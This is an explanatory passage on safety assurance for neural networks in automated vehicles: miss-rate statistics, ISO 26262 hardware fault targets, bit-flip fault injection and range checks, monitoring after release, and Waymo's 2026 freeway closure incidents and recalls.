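| 4 | Unknown structure | Wet leaves stick to signs in autumn, and nobody has thought of them | Search for new conditions, or restrict where the car drives |

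The uncertainty becomes harder to quantify from the top of the table to the bottom. A team that collects another 100,000 rainy-night approaches in the same city will get a very narrow interval around a figure that may be wrong for the country as a whole. Burton and Herd conclude that a safety argument always needs qualitative reasoning as well as statistics, and that a manufacturer may have to simplify the conditions of use until the remaining uncertainty is acceptable.

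The scheme helps an assessor ask the right questions but does not measure the gap. An analyst can at least show how much a doubtful assumption matters. If the miss rate on unlit roads could be three times as high as in the city, and most of the fleet's night driving is on unlit roads, the contribution of rainy nights rises from 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ to as much as 7.5 × 10⁻⁴. Publishing this figure next to the statistical interval is more informative than adding another decimal place.

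### From clusters of errors back to causes

Rainy nights made up about 0.5% of the approaches in the test but 5 of the 12 misses. If misses were spread evenly across approaches, the team would expect 0.06 misses on rainy nights, so chance is not a credible explanation unless the team searched hundreds of features for a pattern. Among 200 irrelevant features, about ten will look significant at the usual 5% level. The team has to treat a cluster found by searching as a hypothesis and test it on new data.

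"Rainy night" also describes the conditions of the misses without explaining them. Suppose an engineer notices bright street lamps in all five approaches. The team then drives 2,000 rainy-night approaches beside such lamps and 2,000 on unlit streets. The component misses 40 signs beside the lamps and one on the unlit streets. The likely cause is lamplight scattering in the drops on the windscreen, and a water-shedding coating may prevent more misses than another 10,000 training images would.

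Developers can also look for patterns in failures produced in simulation. In the truck experiment, *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* used principal component analysis, which finds the main ways data vary, to group the failures by their noise patterns. The engineers could then trace a whole group to a specific flaw in perception instead of studying each failure separately.

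After a correction, the team needs about 6,000 new approaches without a miss to show that the miss rate on rainy nights has fallen from 0.5% to below 0.05%. If the correction involved retraining, the results for day and dry night come from the old network. They can support a prior for the new one, but Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to the harm a bad correction can do, and that only long operation without failure shows that it has done none.

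Each round also improves reliability less than the one before, because the most frequent causes of failure tend to show up first. Littlewood and Strigini illustrate this with a military command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the total testing time rose almost 12-fold, from 6,380 to 74,364 units, while the estimated mean time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054.

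Burton and Herd therefore include a safety analysis in every cycle of data collection, training and testing. If the cycles do not reach the target, the developers have to report the known weakness to the engineers responsible for the whole car, who can add another source of information or restrict the conditions of use. If the stop-sign car stayed off the road on rainy nights, its estimated miss rate would fall from 29 to fewer than 4 signs in 100,000.

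## Random hardware faults in the processor that runs the network

An error rate measured in road tests applies to the network running on a working processor. If radiation flips a bit in the memory that holds the weights, or a transistor fails, the car runs a slightly different network from the one the team tested. ISO 26262 covers such random hardware failures and provides numerical targets for them, which it rarely does for other faults.

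### The hardware targets

In Part 5 of the standard, ISO (2018) offers two ways to judge whether random hardware failures violate a safety goal rarely enough. Engineers can examine each cause separately, or they can calculate one overall rate, the probabilistic metric for random hardware failures (PMHF). The usual unit is the FIT ("failures in time"), which is one failure in a billion hours. *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics* (2016) lists the targets from the first edition:

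| ASIL of the safety goal | PMHF target | In FIT | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Below 10⁻⁸ per hour | 10 | Required |
| C | Below 10⁻⁷ per hour | 100 | Required |
| B | Below 10⁻⁷ per hour | 100 | Recommended |
| A | None | – | – |

*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives the same values. The target applies to all the hardware combined that can violate the safety goal. If a control unit uses 3 of the 10 FIT, 7 are left for the camera, the wiring and the rest of that hardware.

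Few complex chips would meet such a target without help, so engineers add safety mechanisms, such as error-correcting memory or a check that a current is plausible. Diagnostic coverage is the share of a part's failures that a mechanism detects and brings under control. The rest is the residual rate:

residual rate = raw rate × (1 − diagnostic coverage).

In the 2016 paper's example, a chip that drives a power steering motor has a raw failure rate of 28 FIT. A current check with 90% coverage reduces this to 2.8 FIT.

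Suppose the stop-sign car's processor has a raw failure rate of 500 FIT. With 90% coverage, 50 FIT remain, which is five times the ASIL D target for the whole safety goal. With 99% coverage, 5 FIT remain. If the processor is allowed only 3 FIT of that target, it needs 99.4% coverage.

The 495 FIT of faults that a 99% mechanism covers become dangerous if the mechanism has already failed unnoticed. If the mechanism fails at 100 FIT and nobody tests it during 8,000 hours of driving, it is not working for 0.04% of that time on average, which adds about 0.2 FIT. Testing it at every start makes this negligible. ISO has a separate metric for such hidden faults, and according to the chip maker Renesas, ASIL D calls for coverage of more than 90% of them.

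Texas Instruments (2021) estimates a raw rate of 19.31 FIT and a PMHF of 3.67 FIT for an automotive chip, though not one that runs neural networks. Such estimates depend on assumptions. In one set, Texas Instruments assumes the neutron radiation found at sea level in New York and by default treats half of the transient faults in digital logic and memory as harmless. For a neural network, engineers can measure the share of harmless faults instead of assuming it.

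### What one flipped bit does

Many networks store each weight as a 32-bit floating-point number. One bit holds the sign, eight hold the exponent, which sets the order of magnitude, and 23 hold the digits (the mantissa). Take a weight of 0.5. If the last mantissa bit flips, the weight becomes 0.50000006, a negligible change. If the sign bit flips, it becomes −0.5. If the highest exponent bit flips, it becomes about 1.7 × 10³⁸, and the error spreads through the layers that follow. *V-ABFT* (2026) ranks the three kinds of flip in the same order and includes BF16, a 16-bit format that also has eight exponent bits. An 8-bit integer has no exponent, so a single flip can change it by at most half its range.

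A bit flip in a weight affects every image until the processor reloads the weights, but a flip in an intermediate result affects only the image being processed.

### Measuring the harmful share

In a fault-injection experiment, engineers flip a bit on purpose, run the network and compare its output with the fault-free output. *Balancing Robustness and Efficiency in Embedded DNNs Through Activation Function Selection* (Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe, 2025) applies this method to a network that assigns every pixel of a driving scene to a class, such as road or vehicle, flipping up to 1,550 random bits per layer and counting the pixels that change class. It compares versions of the network with different activation functions, which transform the output of each layer. The common ReLU function lets positive values grow without limit, while the hard sigmoid keeps all values between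 0 and 1.

| Version of the network | Average error rate after one flip |
|---|---|
| ReLU, 32-bit | 4.21% |
| Hard sigmoid, 32-bit | 2.30% |
| ReLU, pruned, 32-bit | 6.16% |
| ReLU, pruned, 8-bit weights | 0.76% |

Bit flips in the mantissa caused hardly any errors. Flips of the highest exponent bit changed 35% of pixels on average in the unpruned ReLU network and 15% in the network that used the bounded hard-sigmoid function. The hard sigmoid lost some accuracy on fault-free hardware, so a team that chose it for the stop-sign network might prevent some very rare hardware errors but introduce more frequent ordinary ones.

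Pruning, which removes the less useful parts of a network, made each bit flip more harmful. It also cut the ReLU network from 31 million parameters to 0.32 million, so radiation would hit a parameter about a hundredth as often. Multiplying the two effects gives roughly 1.5% of the original damage per hour. Comparing only the error rates per flip would therefore favor the unpruned network, even though it would suffer more damage per hour.

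The network is especially sensitive to bit flips in a few positions. In its last layer, it adds a constant, called a bias, to each class's score. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues found that one flip of the highest exponent bit in a bias can make the network predict that class everywhere or never again. In the stop-sign network, one such flip could make the network miss every stop sign until the next restart.

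### From the network to the car

A changed output does not always change what the car does. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues therefore injected faults into the network of openpilot, an open-source driver assistance system, while it drove a simulated car (*Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, 2026). They flipped two bits at a time, because common error-correcting memory repairs one flipped bit but not two. They tested each of five types of fault 20 times in each of four traffic scenarios, for 400 runs in total.

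When the two weights were chosen at random, the car came too close to the vehicle ahead in 0.5% of runs and never crashed. It left its lane in 1% of runs, the same rate as without any fault. When the most damaging bits were found by search and flipped at a critical moment, 85.5% of runs ended in a crash. That figure does not measure how often radiation would hit those bits, and there are over 53 billion possible pairs. The failure rate for truly random flips could be higher than the random trials suggest, because those trials flipped only sign bits and the search found many of the damaging bits in the exponent. The memory would normally detect a double flip even though it cannot repair it, so a car that reloaded its weights after such a warning would limit the damage.

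To estimate a failure rate, engineers need to inject many random flips across every kind of bit. *TreeFI* (Bires, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number by grouping stored values that react similarly to a flip, testing each group and weighting the results by how common each group is. For the intermediate values of one small network, this took 34,934 injections, compared with 9.4 million for an exhaustive campaign, and the estimates stayed within one percentage point of the exhaustive results.

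That margin depends on a precise estimate of the harmful share of the stop-sign processor's 500 FIT. An error of one percentage point in that share would change the result by 5 FIT, half the ASIL D target. Bires and colleagues also caution that real faults can damage several bits at once or be correlated in time and place, which single bit flips simulated in software do not reproduce.

Permanent faults are worse for a detector than these experiments suggest. *Hardware faults that matter* (Qutub, Geissler and colleagues, 2022) reports that one transient bit flip could add more than 100 phantom objects to an image or erase about 90% of the correct detections. The program that confirms stop signs over several images would filter out many errors confined to one image, but it offers little protection against permanent faults. When Qutub and colleagues fixed a single bit at 1, phantom objects persisted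 through a whole video sequence and real ones stayed missing.

### Range checks

The harmful flips mostly produce huge numbers, so a simple check can find them. Before release, engineers run the network on many ordinary images and record the largest and smallest values at selected layers. In the car, a check after each of these layers compares the layer's values with the recorded limits. The check can then raise an alarm or replace an excessive value. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (2020) introduced a version that cuts such values back to the limit.

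Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured how well this works on three image classifiers. Without protection, one random bit flip in a weight made about 2% of classifications wrong. About 99% of these errors occurred alongside values outside the limits. Setting excessive values to zero worked better overall than cutting them back to the limit, and reduced errors by a factor of more than 38.

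Nearly all the errors came from flips in the highest exponent bit, which is one bit in 32 and so receives 3.1% of random flips. For one of the classifiers, a flip in that bit must have caused it to misclassify more than half of the images. Because a flipped weight stays in memory, it is cautious to assume that all flips in that bit are dangerous and to use 3.1% in a calculation instead of 2%.

Suppose 300 of the stop-sign processor's 500 FIT are flips in the weight memory. Counting half of them as harmless by default leaves 150 FIT. Counting only 3% as dangerous instead leaves 9 FIT, and a range check with 99% coverage reduces that to 0.09 FIT. The other 200 FIT come from faults elsewhere, such as in the control logic, and need their own diagnostics. An assessor should accept the 3% figure only if the team has repeated the experiment on its own network, in the number format the car uses,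 and repeats it after retraining or compression.

Range checks miss faults that leave every value within the limits. They can also flag harmless faults; in one of the classifiers, about 18% of the alarms for bit flips in intermediate results were for faults that did not change the classification. Replacing a bad value hides the fault without repairing it, so the car should also record the event and reload the weights.

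A newer alternative monitors the classifier's output instead of its internal values. *ESupNNet* (Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso, 2026) adds a small second network that uses the relations between classes to detect when a damaged weight has caused a wrong answer. The paper reports over 90% accuracy for single errors. Before using this figure as diagnostic coverage, an analyst would have to find out whether it also counts fault-free cases that the second network correctly did not flag.

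None of these checks helps with errors caused by low sun, because every internal value can be normal when the network fails to detect a dark sign against a bright sky.

### A battery charge estimator under two standards

*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, the case study of a network that estimates a battery's charge, shows how a team can divide such work between two standards. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which can then overheat and release gas into the passenger compartment. As with the stop-sign car, ISO/PAS 8800 covers the network and the AI system as a whole, and ISO 26262 covers the rest.

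A monitor, which is a simple conventional program, reads the battery's voltage and temperature and can block the network's output. Like the limiter in a lane-keeping assistant, it is simple enough to develop to a high ASIL. But if there are failures that it cannot catch, the network must still meet part of the safety requirement. The study assigns each sensor failure listed in ISO 26262, such as a constant offset or a signal stuck at a plausible value, to the monitor, the network or both.

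The experiments simulated permanent faults by fixing one bit at 0 or 1 in the network's inputs. These inputs were voltage, current and temperature, each a 64-bit number scaled between 0 and 1. Faults in the voltage caused the largest errors in the network's estimate and faults in the temperature the smallest, although bits stuck at 0 distorted the temperature data most. Some faults had an effect only at certain charge levels. For example, with one exponent bit of the voltage stuck at 1, the estimate was correct until the charge fell below about 44%.

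In this number format, that bit is already 1 in any value from 0.5 up to 1, so the fault changes nothing there. Once the scaled voltage has fallen to 0.4, the fault turns it into 1.6. A range check on the inputs would catch this, since no correct input exceeds 1, but it would miss a neighbouring bit stuck at 0, which turns 0.8 into 0.05, a permitted value. To catch that fault, the monitor would have to compare the reading with the previous one or with another sensor.

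The study's division of work is more useful than its numbers. The faults were in the input data, not in the processor or the weights, and the experiment did not include the monitor. The data came from a discharging battery, but the hazard arises during charging. The error measures also treat overestimates and underestimates alike, although only underestimates lead to overcharging.

### Two rates that measure different things

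A supplier may describe a processor as suitable for ASIL D and quote a figure below 10⁻⁸ per hour. The figure says nothing about how often the stop-sign network is wrong. At five signs an hour, a miss rate of 6.4 signs in 100,000 amounts to 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ misses per hour:

| | Hardware | Network on working hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Rate in the example | 10⁻⁸ per hour | 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ per hour |
| Average time between failures | 100 million hours | About 3,100 hours |
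| Evidence | Failure rates of parts, diagnostic coverage, fault injection | Tests on signs that represent real use |
| Conditions that change it | Temperature, radiation, age | Light, weather, region |

The network fails 32,000 times as often as the processor, so making the processor ten times as reliable would barely change the total failure rate. ISO (2026) put the draft third edition of Part 5 to a twelve-week ballot on 14 October. Like the draft of Part 7, it still leaves out nominal performance.

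Conversely, a successful road test is not good evidence about the hardware. The test of 1.5 million signs takes 300,000 hours. At a raw rate of 500 FIT, the processors in the test cars would average 0.15 faults in that time, so there is an 86% chance that the test would include none.

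## Revising the analysis after release

The stop-sign team finishes its tests with an error rate, a fault tree and a list of triggering conditions. These describe one network and the roads during one period. The hardware figures may hold for years, but the network's error rate can be wrong within months even if the network doesn't change. Clause 14 of ISO/PAS 8800 provides for collecting field data and estimating the risk again, but the manufacturer still has to decide how many missed signs are too many.

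### How an estimate goes out of date

The input distribution can change, as it did when the delivery company began driving late shifts. The operational design domain can also grow, usually because the manufacturer chooses to expand it. Waymo, a robotaxi company, opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). In August 2026 the California Public Utilities Commission (2026) approved Waymo's safety plan for a larger service area and a new vehicle model.

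Some triggering conditions are new, such as a redesigned sign. Others, such as a stopped school bus, existed before release but are discovered only in use. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo described cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had switched off its lights or folded in its stop arm.

New roads and new habits change only how often each input occurs, so the team can often keep its measured error rate for each condition and update the weights that represent how common each condition is. Retraining changes which inputs the network gets wrong, so the team has to measure the error rates again.

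### Recording what the car did not see

A car that misses a stop sign does not know that it has missed one. In its log, the junction looks like any junction without a sign. The team therefore has to decide before release what else the car should store, and three comparisons can reveal some of the misses:

- **Another sensor.** The lidar measures an octagonal plate beside the road, but the camera reports no sign.
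- **Later images.** The network confirms a sign only 25 metres from the line, so it must have missed the sign in earlier images. Late confirmations are usually much more common than complete misses, so they can give an earlier warning.
- **The map.** The map shows a sign where the camera reports none. Somebody then has to look at the images, because the road authority may have removed the sign.

All three can fail at the half-hidden new sign by the roadworks. The map lacks it, the digger blocks the lidar as well, and the car may never get a clear view. Such misses are the most dangerous, since nothing else makes the car stop. Reports from passengers, police and other drivers can reveal some of them. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter lists a widely shared video of a car trying to pass a police traffic break among the events behind the ban.

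People can also label a random sample of recorded approaches, which requires no second sensor. At a miss rate of 6.3 in 100,000, a sample of 1,000 approaches would contain 0.06 misses on average, so the team would learn almost nothing from it. A sample of 1,000 rainy-night approaches would contain about five misses.

The team needs to know what share of misses its checks find. If the checks find 60% and the analysis predicted three misses, the team should expect 1.8 in its records. Three recorded misses would seem to match the prediction, although the true number was probably about five. The cars also have to count the signs they pass in each kind of light and weather, so that the team can calculate a miss rate for each.

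### Is nine too many?

Suppose a pilot fleet drives in the dry region where the team did its tests and passes 47,000 stop signs a quarter. The measured rate predicts three misses, but the fleet records nine. (For simplicity, assume that the checks find every miss.) If misses are rare and independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly k misses is

P(k) = e^(−μ) × μᵏ / k!,

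where μ is the predicted number. With μ = 3, the probabilities for nine, ten, eleven and so on add up to about 0.4%. Chance is a poor explanation for nine misses.

A lower alarm threshold gives more false alarms but finds a real change sooner:

| Alarm at | Chance of an alarm if the rate is as predicted | Chance of an alarm if the rate has doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 6 or more misses | 8.4% | 55% |
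| 7 or more misses | 3.4% | 39% |
| 9 or more misses | 0.4% | 15% |

A team that waits for nine misses in a quarter would overlook a doubled rate in most quarters, so it should also add up the misses across quarters. Six misses in one quarter are unremarkable, but six in each of four quarters make 24 where the team predicted 12. If the predicted rate were correct, a total of 24 or more would occur only about 0.15% of the time.

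The 0.4% figure is correct only if the prediction is exact, but the prediction came from a test with only 12 misses. The fleet has now passed about a quarter as many signs as the test cars did. If the rate has not changed, each of the 21 misses in the test and the field together had about a one in five chance of falling in the field. The probability that nine or more fell in the field is about 1.4%, which is nearly four times the earlier figure but still low enough to be good reason to investigate.

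The next step is to compare the number of signs in each condition with the plan:

| Condition | Signs planned | Misses predicted | Signs actually passed | Misses predicted for these signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 36,900 | 0.7 | 35,600 | 0.7 |
| Dry night | 9,850 | 1.0 | 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Rainy night | 250 | 1.2 | 1,400 | 7.0 |
| All | 47,000 | 3.0 | 47,000 | 8.7 |

In this illustration, the quarter was unusually wet, and nine misses are about what the old rates predict for such weather. The network performs as it did in the test, but the car misses three times as many signs as planned. The team therefore has to revise the risk estimate, at least if such weather is likely to return. If the weather had matched the plan and six of the misses had happened by day, the team would have to look for a new triggering condition.

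### Reopening the analysis and restricting the car

The team should set its thresholds before release, because once misses have occurred, somebody will find a reason to discount some of them. For example, the team might decide that engineers review the recordings at six misses and that the car stops driving in the affected condition at nine. Some events should reopen the analysis regardless of the number of misses, such as a miss that fits no condition on the list or one that no other source caught. Any planned change to the camera, the network or the service area should also reopen it.

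A manufacturer needs less certainty to restrict a function than to explain a fault, because it can lift the restriction later. Waymo did this for flooded roads. On faster roads, its cars could slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that might be too deep to cross, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). As an interim remedy, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it developed the final one, according to NHTSA's acknowledgement of the recall. All affected cars had the interim update by 20 April, more than two weeks before the date of the recall report.

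A restriction also stops the fleet from collecting data about the restricted conditions. If the stop-sign car stays off the road on rainy nights, the team has to test the correction with supervised cars, on a track, or in simulation.

### Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes

Waymo went through most of these steps twice in 2026:

| Date | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six events in Phoenix in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones | Freeway restrictions until operational changes were in place |
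| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction | Freeway restrictions, a recall of 3,871 vehicles and new software |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight incidents in closed lanes | A software update on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three cars entered a closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame | California's restriction, a nationwide pause and a recall of 4,488 vehicles |

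The first two rows come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted on 2 July. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other freeway hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo began installing it on 16 June and resumed some freeway driving on 25 June.

The autumn figures come from Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, who adds that Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. The day after the Burlingame closure, another car tried to overtake police who were holding back traffic and briefly drove onto the shoulder. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The order covers both the deployment permit and the driverless-testing permit, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo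 Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The department found an "imminent hazard to public safety" and referred to earlier corrective actions after the May incidents, as quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. The restriction stays until Waymo shows that its correction works.

Waymo then stopped freeway driving across the United States. It had freeway service in five areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, one for closed lanes and one for places where a person directs traffic by hand. One of the recalls still had no final remedy on 30 November.

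Waymo has published little about the cause. In its July report, it attributes the May events to giving other hazards too much priority, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both, and it leaves the form's separate field for the cause empty. An analyst would count a failure to recognise cones in a detector's miss rate, but not a wrong priority, because the car can make that mistake after detecting every cone, much as the stop-sign car's planner deleted a sign that the network had found.

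Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, quotes the November recall report, which describes the 6 November update as a way to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". At the earlier rate of eight incidents in 37 days, we would expect 0.65 incidents in the next three days, and the chance of three or more would be only about 3%. But the three cars involved in those three days entered the same closure. If they count as one event, the result is unremarkable, because the chance of at least one event in three days was about 48% at the old rate. We therefore can't tell from these numbers whether the update reduced the rate, but the incidents do show that the hazard remained, which the DMV did not need a significance test to establish.

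The incidents in April and May also came in groups, with five on one day and seven on another. A closure can mislead every car that reaches it, so one weakness can cause several incidents across a fleet within hours. The stop-sign manufacturer should count affected junctions as well as misses, and have a way to warn the rest of the fleet after the first miss.

### A good average and a bad condition

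Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports the restriction alongside the company's crash record. Waymo says that over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82%. These figures imply about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,025 for human drivers. Waymo made this comparison itself, but an independent study also found a lower crash rate. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reports the study's result as 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles.

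The 82% figure and the DMV's finding can both be right. None of the 11 autumn incidents injured anyone, so a count of injury crashes would exclude them, however close the cars came to a road worker. They also happened after the period the data covers.

Even crashes in closed lanes would barely have changed the average. If, for example, closed lanes made up 0.1% of the miles and the cars had injury crashes there at ten times the average human rate, that would add about ten crashes to the 185, and the reduction would fall from 82% to 81%. Someone looking only at the average would miss a serious danger to the people working behind the cones.

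The comparison may not cover freeways. An earlier version of Waymo's safety page, with data through December 2025, used human crash rates on surface streets, and EVwire describes the March 2026 update the same way. If the June figures follow that method, they are evidence about driving on surface streets and offer little help in judging a freeway closure.

For the same reason, the DMV would need evidence about closures, rather than a good overall record, to justify lifting its restriction. Waymo's July report counts the cars that entered construction zones but not those that handled them correctly, so it cannot be used to calculate an error rate per closure. A daily incident rate gives a rough idea of how much driving would be needed. To show with 95% confidence that incidents had become ten times rarer than in October, the fleet would need to go about 139 days without one while driving as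 much on freeways each day as it did then. The true number of days is probably higher because incidents come in groups.

### What retraining leaves standing

Suppose the stop-sign team responds to its nine misses by retraining the network. Much of the analysis is about the road or the rest of the car and survives:

| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Hazards, acceptance criterion and limit on missed signs | Still valid |
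| Share of signs in each condition | Still valid if the cars and their area stay the same |
| List of triggering conditions | Still useful for planning tests, but the new network may have other weaknesses |
| Miss rate in each condition | Measure again |
| Share of the camera's misses that the map also lacks | Measure again, because the network now misses different signs |
| Failure rate of the processor | Still valid, but repeat the bit-flip experiments |

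Researchers disagree about how much new testing the miss rates need. The strictest view treats the retrained network as a new component, so evidence from earlier versions does not count. Littlewood and Strigini's warning about bad corrections supports this view. Every version of the stop-sign car's network would then have to encounter 1.5 million signs without a failure, which no manufacturer that retrains monthly could manage on the road. The template by Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues is less demanding because only the measurements have to be renewed. The conservative Bayesian methods go further and give earlier driving some weight, but they were developed for a car that moves to a new area. Applying them to a new network requires a reason to believe that it behaves like the old one.

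Stored recordings can supply part of that reason. The team runs both networks on the same approaches and looks at the signs that only one of them misses. The new miss rate is then

p(new) = p(old) + a − b,

where a is the share of signs that only the new network misses and b the share that only the old one misses. Suppose the fleet has grown and stored 1.5 million approaches, none of which the developers used for training. The new network finds 60 signs that the old one missed, and misses 20 that the old one found. Its miss rate falls from 6.3 to about 3.6 in 100,000. To establish the change, people need to check only the 80 approaches on which the networks disagree.

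The 20 new misses deserve more attention than the improved average. If 15 of them are signs covered in snow, and the recordings contain 750 such signs, the retrained network newly misses 2% of the snow-covered signs that the fleet passes. The manufacturer can keep the old network, train again, or release the new one with a ban on driving in snow.

This comparison makes renewal much less work, but does not remove the need for it. When both networks miss a sign, the comparison shows no disagreement, so any error in p(old) carries over to the new figure. The recordings also cover only the roads and weather the fleet has already encountered. The strict view is therefore right that developers cannot simply apply the old miss rate to the new network, though replay can provide much of the new evidence before the car returns to the road. The first months after the update need closer monitoring than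 the months before it, with lower alarm thresholds and more labelled samples from the conditions the developers tried to correct.
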